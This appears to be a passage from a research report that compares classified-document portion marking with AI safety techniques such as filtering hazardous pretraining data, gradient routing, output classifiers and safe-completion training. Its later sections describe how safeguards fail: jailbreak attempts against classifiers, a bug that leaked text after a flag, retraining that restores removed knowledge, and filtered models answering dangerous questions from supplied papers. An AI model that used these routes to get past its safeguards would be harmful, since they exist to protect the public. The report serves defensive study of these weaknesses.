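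However, the 5% seems to refer to whole documents. Suppose a CIA report has ten paragraphs, one Secret and nine harmless, and none of them is marked. The report as a whole should be marked SECRET, so a reviewer who checks the document's level will find nothing wrong. But the next writer to use the report still can't tell which nine paragraphs are harmless. A count of over-classified documents leaves out this kind of secrecy, which portion marking is meant to prevent. The reviewers also found that over-classification was much more common at the highest level, affecting 17% of Top Secret documents. Nearly all of the affected documents should have been Secret.

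The CIA specialists noticed that writers generally marked paragraphs, and marked them correctly, in documents for outside readers, such as finished intelligence reports and memos to other agencies. They did not mark emails, cables and spreadsheets meant for colleagues. Writers seem to have marked paragraphs when they could imagine someone needing to pass the information on.

Correct portion markings can also lead to over-classification. A 2016 review at the Transportation Department, summarised by CIGIE, identified this risk in paragraphs that draw on sources at different classification levels. Suppose a report on Cape Morrow includes the sentence "The station's 40 staff cannot detect low-flying aircraft during a power failure." The paragraph is correctly marked (S), but the number of staff is unclassified. Someone who later copies only that number may assume that it is Secret too. The inspector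 general found no case of this at the department. Splitting such paragraphs or marking individual sentences would address the problem, but would give writers more labels to get wrong.

Archivists, who deal with documents decades later, offer some support for portion marking. Officials at the National Archives told GAO that proper portion marking made it significantly easier to declassify historical records. In 1992 the Archives had about 304 million pages awaiting review. Its staff estimated that only 10% of them were classified, but agencies had not always separated classified from unclassified pages before sending them, so the Archives had to store and handle the mixed batches as classified.

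None of these reviews isolates the effect of portion marking. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of trained officials the same facts and the same classification guide. One group would mark each paragraph of its reports, and the other would mark each report only as a whole. Other officials would then write new documents from both sets of reports, and a panel of experts would measure how much harmless information was classified in the new documents. No such experiment seems to have been published, although it would need only fictional secrets and a few dozen participants.

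### What reviewers release on request

Another way to look for unnecessary secrecy is to see how much agencies release when somebody asks them to reconsider. Between 1984 and 1992, agencies reviewed about 1.9 million pages in response to such requests. According to GAO, they released 53% in full and 39% in part, leaving 8% withheld completely. ISOO's figures for fiscal 2014 were similar, with about 62% released in full, 32% in part and 6% not at all. When requesters appealed in the earlier period, agencies released all or part of 93% of the pages they reviewed again.

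These releases do not show that more than 90% of the pages were over-classified. Information becomes less sensitive with time, so a writer may have been right to classify a page that a reviewer later releases. People also choose what to request, so the pages are not a random sample. A page released in part may be missing only one name or nearly all of its text.

The partial releases do support the idea behind portion marking. On about a third of the pages in 2014, reviewers thought they could remove the sensitive text and safely release the rest. But they were working years after the documents were written and had time to consider each page, so their decisions are weak evidence of whether a busy official could identify the same sensitive text while writing the document.

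The same figures suggest that over-classification is partly a problem of documents staying secret too long. In the early 1990s, most writers set no declassification date and instead used a notation that kept the document secret until somebody reviewed it. GAO found the notation on 93% of the State documents, including some about travel plans. A portion marking has no effect on this problem because it gives a paragraph's classification level but no end date.

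### Why classifiers prefer caution

An official who marks a sensitive paragraph (U) may cause a leak and lose a clearance or a job, while one who marks a harmless paragraph (S) will probably never hear about it. That second mistake harms other people, such as an analyst who can't share a report or a historian who waits 30 years for it.

Justice Department staff told their inspector general that they were likely to "err on the side of caution" and would probably classify information if they had any doubt about it. The order in force at the time required the opposite. Some staff mentioned that over-classifying had no consequences.

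The available penalties and rewards did not change this. The 2010 Act lets agencies pay cash awards for accurate classification, and the executive order allows sanctions from a reprimand to dismissal. CIGIE reported that no inspector general, in 2013 or 2016, had found an agency that rewarded anyone for accuracy or punished anyone for a wrong classification decision. The inspectors general also found no agency that had suspended anyone's authority to classify for missing the required training.

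Classification is also a small part of most people's jobs. Managers are supposed to cover it in performance reviews of staff who classify regularly, but at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission seven of nine derivative classifiers told the inspector general that nobody evaluated them on it. The Treasury's inspector general thought employees left markings incomplete because they did not take the time, did not consider the markings important or did not realise that forwarding an email was a classification decision.

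Copying old markings is easier than deciding on new ones, and portion marking can't prevent over-classification if writers copy without checking. In 2013, the State Department's inspector general found one over-classified document among 34. It was a new telegram that contained no classified information, but its writer had copied the classification level and markings from an older one.

An AI developer who pays people to label hazardous passages, and checks only for passages they missed, would create the same incentives. The labellers would soon learn to mark anything doubtful. To avoid this, the developer would also have to check a sample of the passages marked hazardous and count false positives against the labeller.

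### How much classified information is there?

Even a reliable error rate would not show how much unnecessary secrecy exists, because nobody knows how many documents the government classifies. Agencies used to send ISOO an annual estimate of their classification decisions. Under ISOO's guidance, they typically counted for two weeks each quarter, then multiplied the total by 6.5 to cover the year.

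GAO found that parts of the Defense Department estimated their classification decisions in such different ways that the resulting figures were of questionable accuracy. Some offices counted emails and others left them out. The National Security Agency's estimate fell from 12.5 million decisions in fiscal 2002 to just seven in fiscal 2003, and officials attributed the drop to leaving out emails. One Marine Corps command reported no classification decisions for two years because it had misunderstood what counted as one.

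The last government-wide count of classification decisions covers fiscal 2017. ISOO's report for fiscal 2024 includes spending and the number of officials who can make original classification decisions, but no estimate of total decisions. Counting has not become easier. One agency told ISOO's inspectors that it had created hundreds of classified documents, but most turned out to be email replies or forwarded copies.

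Without good numbers, people have relied on estimates by insiders. A senior Pentagon security official told Congress in 2004 that perhaps 50% of the department's information was over-classified, including information classified at too high a level, which is far above the rates auditors have found. The official may have been guessing, or may have had in mind the paragraphs and policy choices that auditors rarely examine, but we can't tell from the published evidence.

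### Can software do better?

Many agencies already have software that helps with markings. In a typical classification management tool, the user selects a level and a source, and the tool inserts the portion markings, the overall marking and the block of details about the classification decision. It can also check that the overall marking matches the portion markings. The user still chooses the level, so a correctly formatted document can have the wrong level on every paragraph.

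Some of these tools have made over-classification easier. CIGIE described a tool that gave every message in an Energy Department email system the highest marking the system allowed, regardless of content. In 2013, inspectors found errors in all the Defense Department emails they reviewed. The writers had used a marking tool, and the errors often occurred because they had accepted its default setting. A newer State Department tool let people without original classification authority mark their documents as though they had it.

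Lack of training is part of the problem. DHS OIG (2016) found that Homeland Security had introduced a new tool in 2014 without training employees to use it, and many had difficulty marking and sending classified emails. Only nine of the 102 users interviewed had received any training. But the Defense inspector general partly credited marking tools and better training for the fall in errors between 2013 and 2016, and ISOO still recommends the tools.

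A program that chose the level itself would have to analyse the text. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), the study of State Department cables from the 1970s, was an early attempt. Its software identified 90% of the classified cables with fewer than 11% false positives. Among the errors, the researchers found cables that officials had apparently over-classified and others that officials should have classified but had not, so some of the software's labels may have been more accurate than the official ones.

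The State Department later piloted machine learning for declassification. In 2022 and 2023, a program trained on human reviewers' past decisions sorted 25-year-old cables. Officials reported that it agreed with human reviewers at least 97% of the time. It could save reviewers a lot of work, since they otherwise have to read every cable. But deciding whether to release an old cable is easier than choosing a level for each paragraph of a new one.

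Agreement with officials is also a poor test of whether a program reduces over-classification. Suppose officials have marked 1,000 paragraphs (S), and 100 of them should have been (U). A program that imitates the officials perfectly will score 100% and repeat all 100 mistakes, more consistently and much faster than people would. To check the program, an agency would need experts to judge a sample of the paragraphs again without seeing the original labels. The same applies to a developer who uses the decisions of cautious labellers to train software to find hazardous passages.

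The Pentagon's ACME system is the most ambitious attempt so far. Lawrence reported that the October 2026 memorandum ordering the trial said outdated classification and declassification procedures caused "dysfunction" that endangered the department's mission. *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (Federal News Network, November 24, 2026) reported that the department was introducing the system to manage a growing volume of classified material. No figures on the system's accuracy seem to be public yet.

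ACME's results may depend on the quality of its guidance. The CIA specialists wrote in 2015 that thorough classification guides would be a strong foundation for automated tools, and the agency was then writing 23 new ones. If the Pentagon's guides resemble the nine that ISOO examined in fiscal 2024, the software will sometimes have to label a paragraph using a guide that doesn't state a classification level or give a specific reason for classifying.

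## Can hazardous passages be removed from training data while the rest of the document stays?

Hazardous passages can be removed while the rest of the document stays, at least in small experiments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from language models by dropping individual tokens from the training text, and the models kept more of their biology knowledge than when whole documents were dropped. Nobody seems to have published the same test on weapons-related text, or on a model near the size of today's leading ones. The published work on weapons-related text removes whole documents.

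### What deleting whole documents costs

Every filter makes mistakes, and deleting whole documents multiplies them. Suppose a program wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless paragraphs, and a developer deletes any document with a flag in it. A harmless document of 20 paragraphs survives only if the program gets all 20 right, and the chance of that is:

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905

If the developer deletes every document that contains a flagged paragraph, it loses about 9.5% of harmless documents. Deleting only the flagged paragraphs would lose 0.5% of the harmless text.

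This calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes fall at random. Real mistakes would probably cluster, because a paragraph about vaccines is more likely to set off the filter than one about tax law, and if one paragraph of a veterinary article sets it off, its neighbours may too. Clustering reduces the number of documents lost but concentrates the loss in biology and medicine.

Most of the flags would also be wrong, because hazardous text is rare. Suppose 1 paragraph in 10,000 is hazardous and the program catches 95% of those. A million paragraphs would give these results:

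| | Paragraphs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | About 5,000 |

Only about 2% of the flags are right. This share depends heavily on how common the hazard is. With the same error rates, it would reach 44% if 1 paragraph in 240 were hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) happens to give the same share for a real classifier when it catches 98% of its targets. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained that classifier to recognise documents about hazardous biology.

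Wrong flags matter less in a training corpus than in a government archive, because nobody is waiting to read those 5,000 harmless paragraphs and other paragraphs in the corpus probably teach most of the same facts. The 2% would matter if people had to check each flag by hand, since they would read about 54 paragraphs for every hazardous one they found.

### Labelling single tokens

Rathi and Radford mark units much smaller than a paragraph. They wanted models with as little medical knowledge as possible that kept as much other knowledge as they could, including biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons because a model small enough to train cheaply has too little knowledge of weapons for anyone to measure a loss.

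Labelled tokens are harder to find than labelled documents, so the researchers produced their own using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They used an existing one for Google's Gemma 2 model. An AI model wrote a description of each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. The researchers then discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600.

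They then labelled tokens in two steps. First, a token counts as medical if at least two medical features are unusually active on it, meaning four standard deviations above their average. One feature isn't enough, because a general health feature also responds to biochemistry. Second, a token next to a medical token also counts as medical if at least one medical feature is active on it, and this step repeats until it adds no more tokens. The second step is meant to capture all of "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

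Labelling a full training corpus this way would cost too much, so the researchers labelled a sample and trained a cheaper classifier on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, to imitate the labels. The classifier combines two small language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, because the words on both sides help to show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. The final version, with 224 million weights, scored 0.894 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of targets caught and has a maximum of 1. A general-purpose model with 395 million weights scored 0.812.

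These scores measure agreement with the sparse autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes of their own, as officials' markings do.

### Masking a token or replacing it

Suppose a passage has five tokens and the classifier marks tokens 3 and 4 as medical. The simpler method, loss masking, drops their terms from the sum that training tries to lower:

−log p(token 1) − log p(token 2 | token 1) − log p(token 5 | tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4)

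The model gets no practice at predicting tokens 3 and 4, but it still reads them when it predicts token 5. The second method, removal, also puts a placeholder where each marked token was:

−log p(token 1) − log p(token 2 | token 1) − log p(token 5 | tokens 1 and 2, placeholder, placeholder)

A sentence from Cape Morrow illustrates the difference between loss masking and removal: "The backup generator fails about one time in six in cold weather, so keep a torch by every door." If the developer masks the words about the failure rate, the model never learns to write them, but it still processes them while learning to predict the advice about torches, and it may pick up a connection between the two. Removing the words leaves only a gap followed by the advice, as on a redacted page, and the text around the gap makes less sense.

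### What the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on a collection of educational web pages. In one test, using models with 521 million weights, they varied the filter's strictness so that it removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering did.

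In the main result, the largest models trained with medical tokens replaced by placeholders predicted medical text only about as well as unfiltered models trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. For example, if a filtered model cost $7 million to train, it would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model that cost $1,000 with token filtering, or about $230,000 with document filtering.

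The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it probably comes from extending the unfiltered models' trend below the smallest of them. The researchers describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in computing power, a smaller range than a 7,000-fold slowdown. The gap between the two methods is too wide for this to change the conclusion. Both methods also became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models still got better at medicine, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so they fell further behind.

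Predicting text differs from answering questions, so the researchers also gave the largest models multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The filtered models scored close to chance on two of the exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not affect scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science.

The token-filtered models answered ordinary health questions badly. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Other answers were fluent but false, which is a problem in itself for a public chatbot because users may not notice an invented fact as they would a redaction.

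### Retraining and refusals

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can try to restore the missing knowledge by further training. Rathi and Radford tried this with medical papers, counting the tokens each model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. They compared the results with RMU, an "unlearning" method that scrambles a finished model's internal handling of a subject. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masked model three times as many, and the document-filtered model one and a half times as many. So leaving the marked tokens in as context, even without training the model to predict them, seems to preserve something that retraining can use.

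Filtering could also make models harder to control, since a model trained without data on a subject may fail to identify questions about it. The researchers trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

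Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Consistent with this, their filtered models could separate medical tokens from the rest nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model trained this way may recognise that a subject is restricted but be unable to tell one restricted subject from another. It might support a single marking for "withheld", but probably not a scale like (C), (S) and (TS).

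### What happens when labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels to test how much its accuracy affects filtering. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective, but further increases had less effect.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by making it stricter, so that it removes nearly all the hazardous text along with a good deal of harmless text. A large enough model can then learn the harmless subjects from what remains. This worked in the experiments, but the strictest filters lowered performance everywhere. Strict filtering also reverses the government's rule for doubtful cases, under which an official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified.

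The most encouraging result for portion marking is that token classifiers can learn from coarse labels. The researchers had an AI model label whole sentences or whole documents, gave each token the label of its sentence or document, and trained token classifiers on those labels. These classifiers were only slightly worse than the one trained on token labels. Token classifiers could also outperform a much weaker classifier whose labels they were trained on, which document classifiers could not do. A developer could probably have people mark paragraphs, as officials do, and train a classifier to identify the hazardous words within them, though nobody has tested paragraph labels.

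### What medicine can't stand in for

A classifier that can separate medicine from biology may not be able to separate hazardous passages from harmless ones. Medicine is a large subject with its own vocabulary, whereas hazardous content is a small part of biology, chemistry or computing and often uses the same words as the harmless work around it. In the livestock virus article, for example, the two paragraphs on defeating the vaccines share most of their terms with the paragraphs on how the vaccines work.

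The classifier also looks for tokens about medicine, which are not always the tokens that improve a model's medical ability. A general explanation of how to plan an experiment might help someone build a weapon without mentioning weapons. Exam questions and short answers also don't test whether a model could guide someone through weeks of laboratory work.

The token-filtering experiments also used models much smaller than Reflection AI's Beam, which has 501 billion weights, about 280 times as many as the largest model tested (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses, or from a few examples it is given later, for instance by a search tool. Their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, but a company training the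 world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data.

### Filtering weapons-related text by the document

Two groups have filtered text much closer to real hazards, and both deleted whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights, nearly four times the size of the largest token-filtered model. They targeted knowledge related to biological weapons and measured it with questions that experts had written to be relevant to the danger but harmless in themselves.

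The stricter of their two filters deleted any document that contained two or more terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. For the last stage, which uses more specialised material, they also tried sending the flagged documents to the classifier mentioned above, and it cleared nearly half of them.

The filtered models scored at chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The effect of filtering also lasted through training on another 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

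O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount, and that anyone able to run the first hundred steps of such training could afford thousands more. They suspect that suitable text would be harder to get, since the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to produce.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, reports a smaller effect from filtering out documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over chance. Its scores on the harmless tests did not fall significantly, although stricter filtering began to reduce its performance in chemistry and biology.

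The two results are hard to compare because the models, filters and questions all differed. Part of the difference is probably because Chen and colleagues chose a setting that spared harmless science, while O'Brien and colleagues preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. Finer marking ought to ease this trade-off between keeping harmless text and removing hazardous text.

Chen and colleagues also found that a good test score doesn't guarantee a good filter. They compared six kinds of classifier on documents written by AI models. The best, a large model given written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96. But when they added it as a second check on real training text, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suggest that real documents differed too much from the AI-written ones, and that "harmful" may be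 hard to define in instructions. Official classification guides have a similar weakness when they leave too much of the decision to the user.

### Leaving the text in with a tag

A marked paragraph in a government file stays in the file, and the nearest equivalent in training is to keep hazardous text and tag it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scattered a warning token through every segment that their classifier judged unsafe, at a rate of 5% of the segment's length, and never put it in safe text. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to predict the token along with the rest of the text.

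When the model writes, the software keeps several possible continuations at each step and checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next after each one, in effect estimating a marking for the sentence in progress. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities and continues with the best of the rest.

The researchers measured how often models complied with harmful requests after further training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safeguards. A model trained on ordinary web text complied 38.8% of the time. Training only on the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of unsafe text, examples of refusals and lessons about why some things are harmful lowered it to 20.0%, and also adding the tags lowered it to about 8%. Introducing the tags only after the main training gave a rate of about 30%.

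Maini and colleagues mostly studied behaviour, such as harassment, fraud and hateful language, which probably explains why the rise to 43.8% seems to contradict the other experiments, in which removing text made models safer. A model can insult someone using words it learned from polite text, but it can't describe a laboratory method it has never come across unless it can work the method out. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge but not against general tendencies.

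Tagging has a serious weakness for hazardous content. The model still learns the text, much as if a paragraph marked (S) had already gone to every reader. A user who gets around the safeguard can therefore reach the knowledge, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the check. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to methods of this kind.

### Why the markings disappear in the weights

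A training program usually handles many passages at once. It calculates how each passage would change each weight, then applies the average. If four passages would change one weight by +3, −1, +2 and +4 units, the program raises the weight by 2. If the third passage had been marked (S), it would still influence the model, but its marking would be lost after this one step, because nothing in the new value would show that the passage had contributed. Later training would then add many more adjustments to the same weight.

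The government's rule for mixed material would classify all of a model's weights at the level of the most sensitive passage in the training data. Filtering barely helps under that rule. In the example of a million paragraphs, the program caught 95 of the 100 hazardous ones, and the five it missed would be enough to restrict the model as if nobody had filtered the data.

The rule makes sense for a memo because anyone holding it can read the one secret paragraph in full. Five hazardous paragraphs in a million might leave almost nothing usable in a model, or they might matter a great deal if the model learns from few examples. A developer can't tell which from the markings, and has to test what the finished model can do.

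Another approach, gradient routing, controls where the model stores hazardous knowledge by reserving some weights for it. In Shilov and colleagues' version, text marked as hazardous can change only the reserved weights. While the model trains on text marked as safe, the program switches those weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unmarked text can change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should remove the hazardous knowledge. This separation resembles the government's preference for moving classified material to a separate addendum.

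This method works well even when some labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. When they left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the deletion it knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about a million tokens. Once the labelled text had taught Spanish to the part of the model that was later deleted, most of what the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish seems to have been stored there too. With filtering, the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

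They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, using labels for whole articles. For any given level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. The additional penalty was equivalent to about 5% of the computing power. Restoring the biology by retraining took seven times as many tokens as after RMU, and about as many as after strict document filtering. These are very small models, and neither Spanish nor encyclopaedia biology is dangerous.

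*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, adds a removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. A developer can keep or delete each of the four modules, so one training run can produce 16 different models, whereas filtering would need 16 runs.

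In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. When the researchers withheld half the labels, GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering did. Deleting a module made more difference in larger models, but they still did better than smaller ones on the subjects they were supposed to have lost.

GRAM's modules separate knowledge by subject rather than by passage, so a vetted virologist would get all of virology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that none of the company's production models uses GRAM and that perhaps none ever will. It adds that some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, in which case better labels would not help.

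### What developers do now

At least one developer already edits within documents, though for a different purpose. Reflection AI reports that it used automated filters to "detect, remove, or redact" content in Beam's training corpus, and that it removed sensitive personal information from the whole corpus. It also filtered out sexual and similar material, and it plans to add filters designed for individual harms. Laboratory techniques are harder to redact than phone numbers because they lack a recognisable form and are easier to infer from the surrounding text.

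Other companies filter for weapons-related text but say little about how. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered harmful content from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies could certainly filter this way but were "incredibly secretive" about their training. O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any company filters paragraph by paragraph.

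### Hazardous text that arrives later

A filter controls only what a model learns in training. A user can still paste a hazardous passage into a question, or the model can find one through a search tool.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information when it was supplied to them. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. Without the summaries, the filtered models lacked most of the knowledge they needed. When given the relevant summary, they did well, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had preserved their general ability to read and reason, as the researchers intended, and that ability works equally well on dangerous text. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness.

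How much removing a hazardous passage matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find a hazardous paper can read it without a model's help. But a model might explain the paper to someone who couldn't have followed it alone, or combine it with other papers.

Further training can provide some protection. Models trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts their internal processing of harmful text, resisted answering even when given the summary. However, no defence worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text. A company that keeps its weights private can prevent the retraining and check answers before they reach the user.

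The weakness could be useful to such a company. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model and a database of the sensitive material. Each passage in the database would still be a separate piece of text, so it could carry its own marking, and the company could decide who could have it.

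## Can a model withhold one passage and answer the rest?

A model can leave a dangerous detail out of an answer and still help with the rest of the question, and OpenAI has trained its models to do so since GPT-5 in 2025. This differs from portion marking because the model writes around the detail and nobody labels the passages. A closer equivalent would be a program that replaces one paragraph of an answer with a notice and delivers the rest. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to offer this. When a checking program flags an answer, they generally stop the whole answer or pass the request to a weaker model.

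Suppose someone asks for a short history of Harrow fever, an invented disease of sheep. An answer with one passage withheld might look like this:

> 1. (Open) Harrow fever appeared in March 1987 on two farms near the town of Ellery.
>
> 2. (Open) Vets mistook it for pneumonia at first, and by June it had reached 61 farms.
>
> 3. (Open) The government closed livestock markets for ten weeks and paid farmers for the sheep they had to slaughter.
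>
> 4. (Withheld) This paragraph is about laboratory work on the virus. Approved researchers can apply to read it.
>
> 5. (Open) A vaccine arrived in 1989, and vets saw the last case two years later.

The reader gets four paragraphs out of five and learns roughly what the missing one is about. A developer could also restrict something larger or smaller than a paragraph, with these effects on the same question:

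| Unit restricted | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Account | No history, and perhaps no further use of the model |
| Conversation | No history, and no answers to later questions in the same conversation |
| Request | A refusal before the model writes anything |
| Whole answer | Nothing, or a fragment, because a program stops the answer at paragraph 4 |
| Passage | Paragraphs 1, 2, 3 and 5, with a notice in place of 4 |
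| Token | All five paragraphs, with some words of paragraph 4 missing |

Software can easily block any token by setting its probability to zero before it picks the next token. But few words are hazardous in themselves, and a model that couldn't write one word would probably use another.

### How an output classifier stops an answer

An output classifier is a separate program that reads a model's answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a design from Anthropic that starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model writes many questions and answers of both kinds, and the classifier is trained on them. The constitution serves much the same purpose as a security classification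 guide. When the developer changes the constitution, software can produce new examples and retrain the classifier.

After each new token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. For the Harrow fever history, the estimate might stay near 0.02 for three paragraphs and then climb as paragraph 4 gets into laboratory methods. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer would end partway through paragraph 4, so the model would never write paragraph 5, which is harmless.

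The classifier works on whole answers because of how it learns. Each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the complete text. For a harmful answer of T tokens, training tries to lower this sum:

−log p(harm | token 1) − log p(harm | tokens 1 and 2) − … − log p(harm | tokens 1 to T)

Here p is the classifier's estimate of harm after reading that much of the answer. (Sharma and colleagues add a term that preserves the classifier's ability to predict text.) The sentence about two farms near Ellery therefore counts as the start of a harmful answer, although the sentence itself is harmless. The classifier learns to predict whether an answer will become harmful, which helps to stop the answer early but doesn't identify the paragraph to remove.

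One version of the method also carries forward the highest estimate so far, because the software can't resume an answer after stopping it. One bad paragraph therefore sets the score for everything after it, much as the most highly classified paragraph in a memo sets the memo's overall marking.

To withhold passages, a developer would have to score each paragraph separately, and would probably want labelled paragraphs to train on. A lack of paragraph labels may not be a serious obstacle, since Rathi and Radford's token classifiers learned well from labels for whole documents.

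Whole-answer classifiers have done well in tests. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to make a guarded model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, they extracted some harmful information, but nobody got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One attempt briefly looked successful because a software bug let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. That is about a paragraph, so a program that withholds passages would need to finish checking text before releasing it.

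The version in that test refused too many harmless requests. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improved on this design by having the classifier read the answer together with the question. A sentence such as "Yes, the second one" is unclear without the question, so a program that judged each paragraph of an answer in isolation would miss some of the hazardous ones. In portion marking, by contrast, each label depends on the portion's own words.

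Checking in two stages also reduces the computation needed. A very lightweight check, which reuses the model's internal activity, screens everything, and a more accurate check screens only what the first one flags. During training, the lightweight check averages its scores over a run of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't get a whole answer flagged. It in effect scores short passages, although a confirmed flag still stops the entire answer.

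The new system needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' first question-and-answer classifier. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% at the earlier rate. In 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found one approach that made the model answer all eight test questions in full detail. Experts did find one against an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

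Neither rate distinguishes correct flags from mistaken ones. Hazardous requests are rare, so many of the 500 are probably mistakes. Most flags in a training corpus would be mistakes for the same reason.

### Training the model to leave out the detail

A classifier can only stop what a model has started to write. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write a safe answer in the first place. For each practice answer, one score, s, measures how well the answer keeps to the safety policy, and another, h, measures how much it helps the user. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

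r = h × s

With invented scores, the Harrow fever question might work out like this:

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, including the laboratory methods | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| History without the methods, and a reason for leaving them out | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious safety violation. A minor or borderline violation lowers s only partly. If the model can't safely answer any of the question, it can still earn a reward by explaining why and suggesting an alternative.

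OpenAI's earlier method trained models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with this method using a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered one wording in full and refused another entirely, though both asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the electrical specifications but referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for the supplier.

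The test in the policy behind the new training is whether an answer would make harmful action materially easier, much like the government's damage test. But if users say they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

To compare the two methods, OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated answers to 2,000 real prompts on topics related to illegal behaviour:

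| | Trained to refuse | Trained for safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Smaller models: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

In the remaining comparisons of helpfulness, the reviewers called a tie.

An AI grader scored answers to 620 prompts about biological risks. The smaller model trained for safe completions was as safe as its counterpart and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. The remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less serious. The grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

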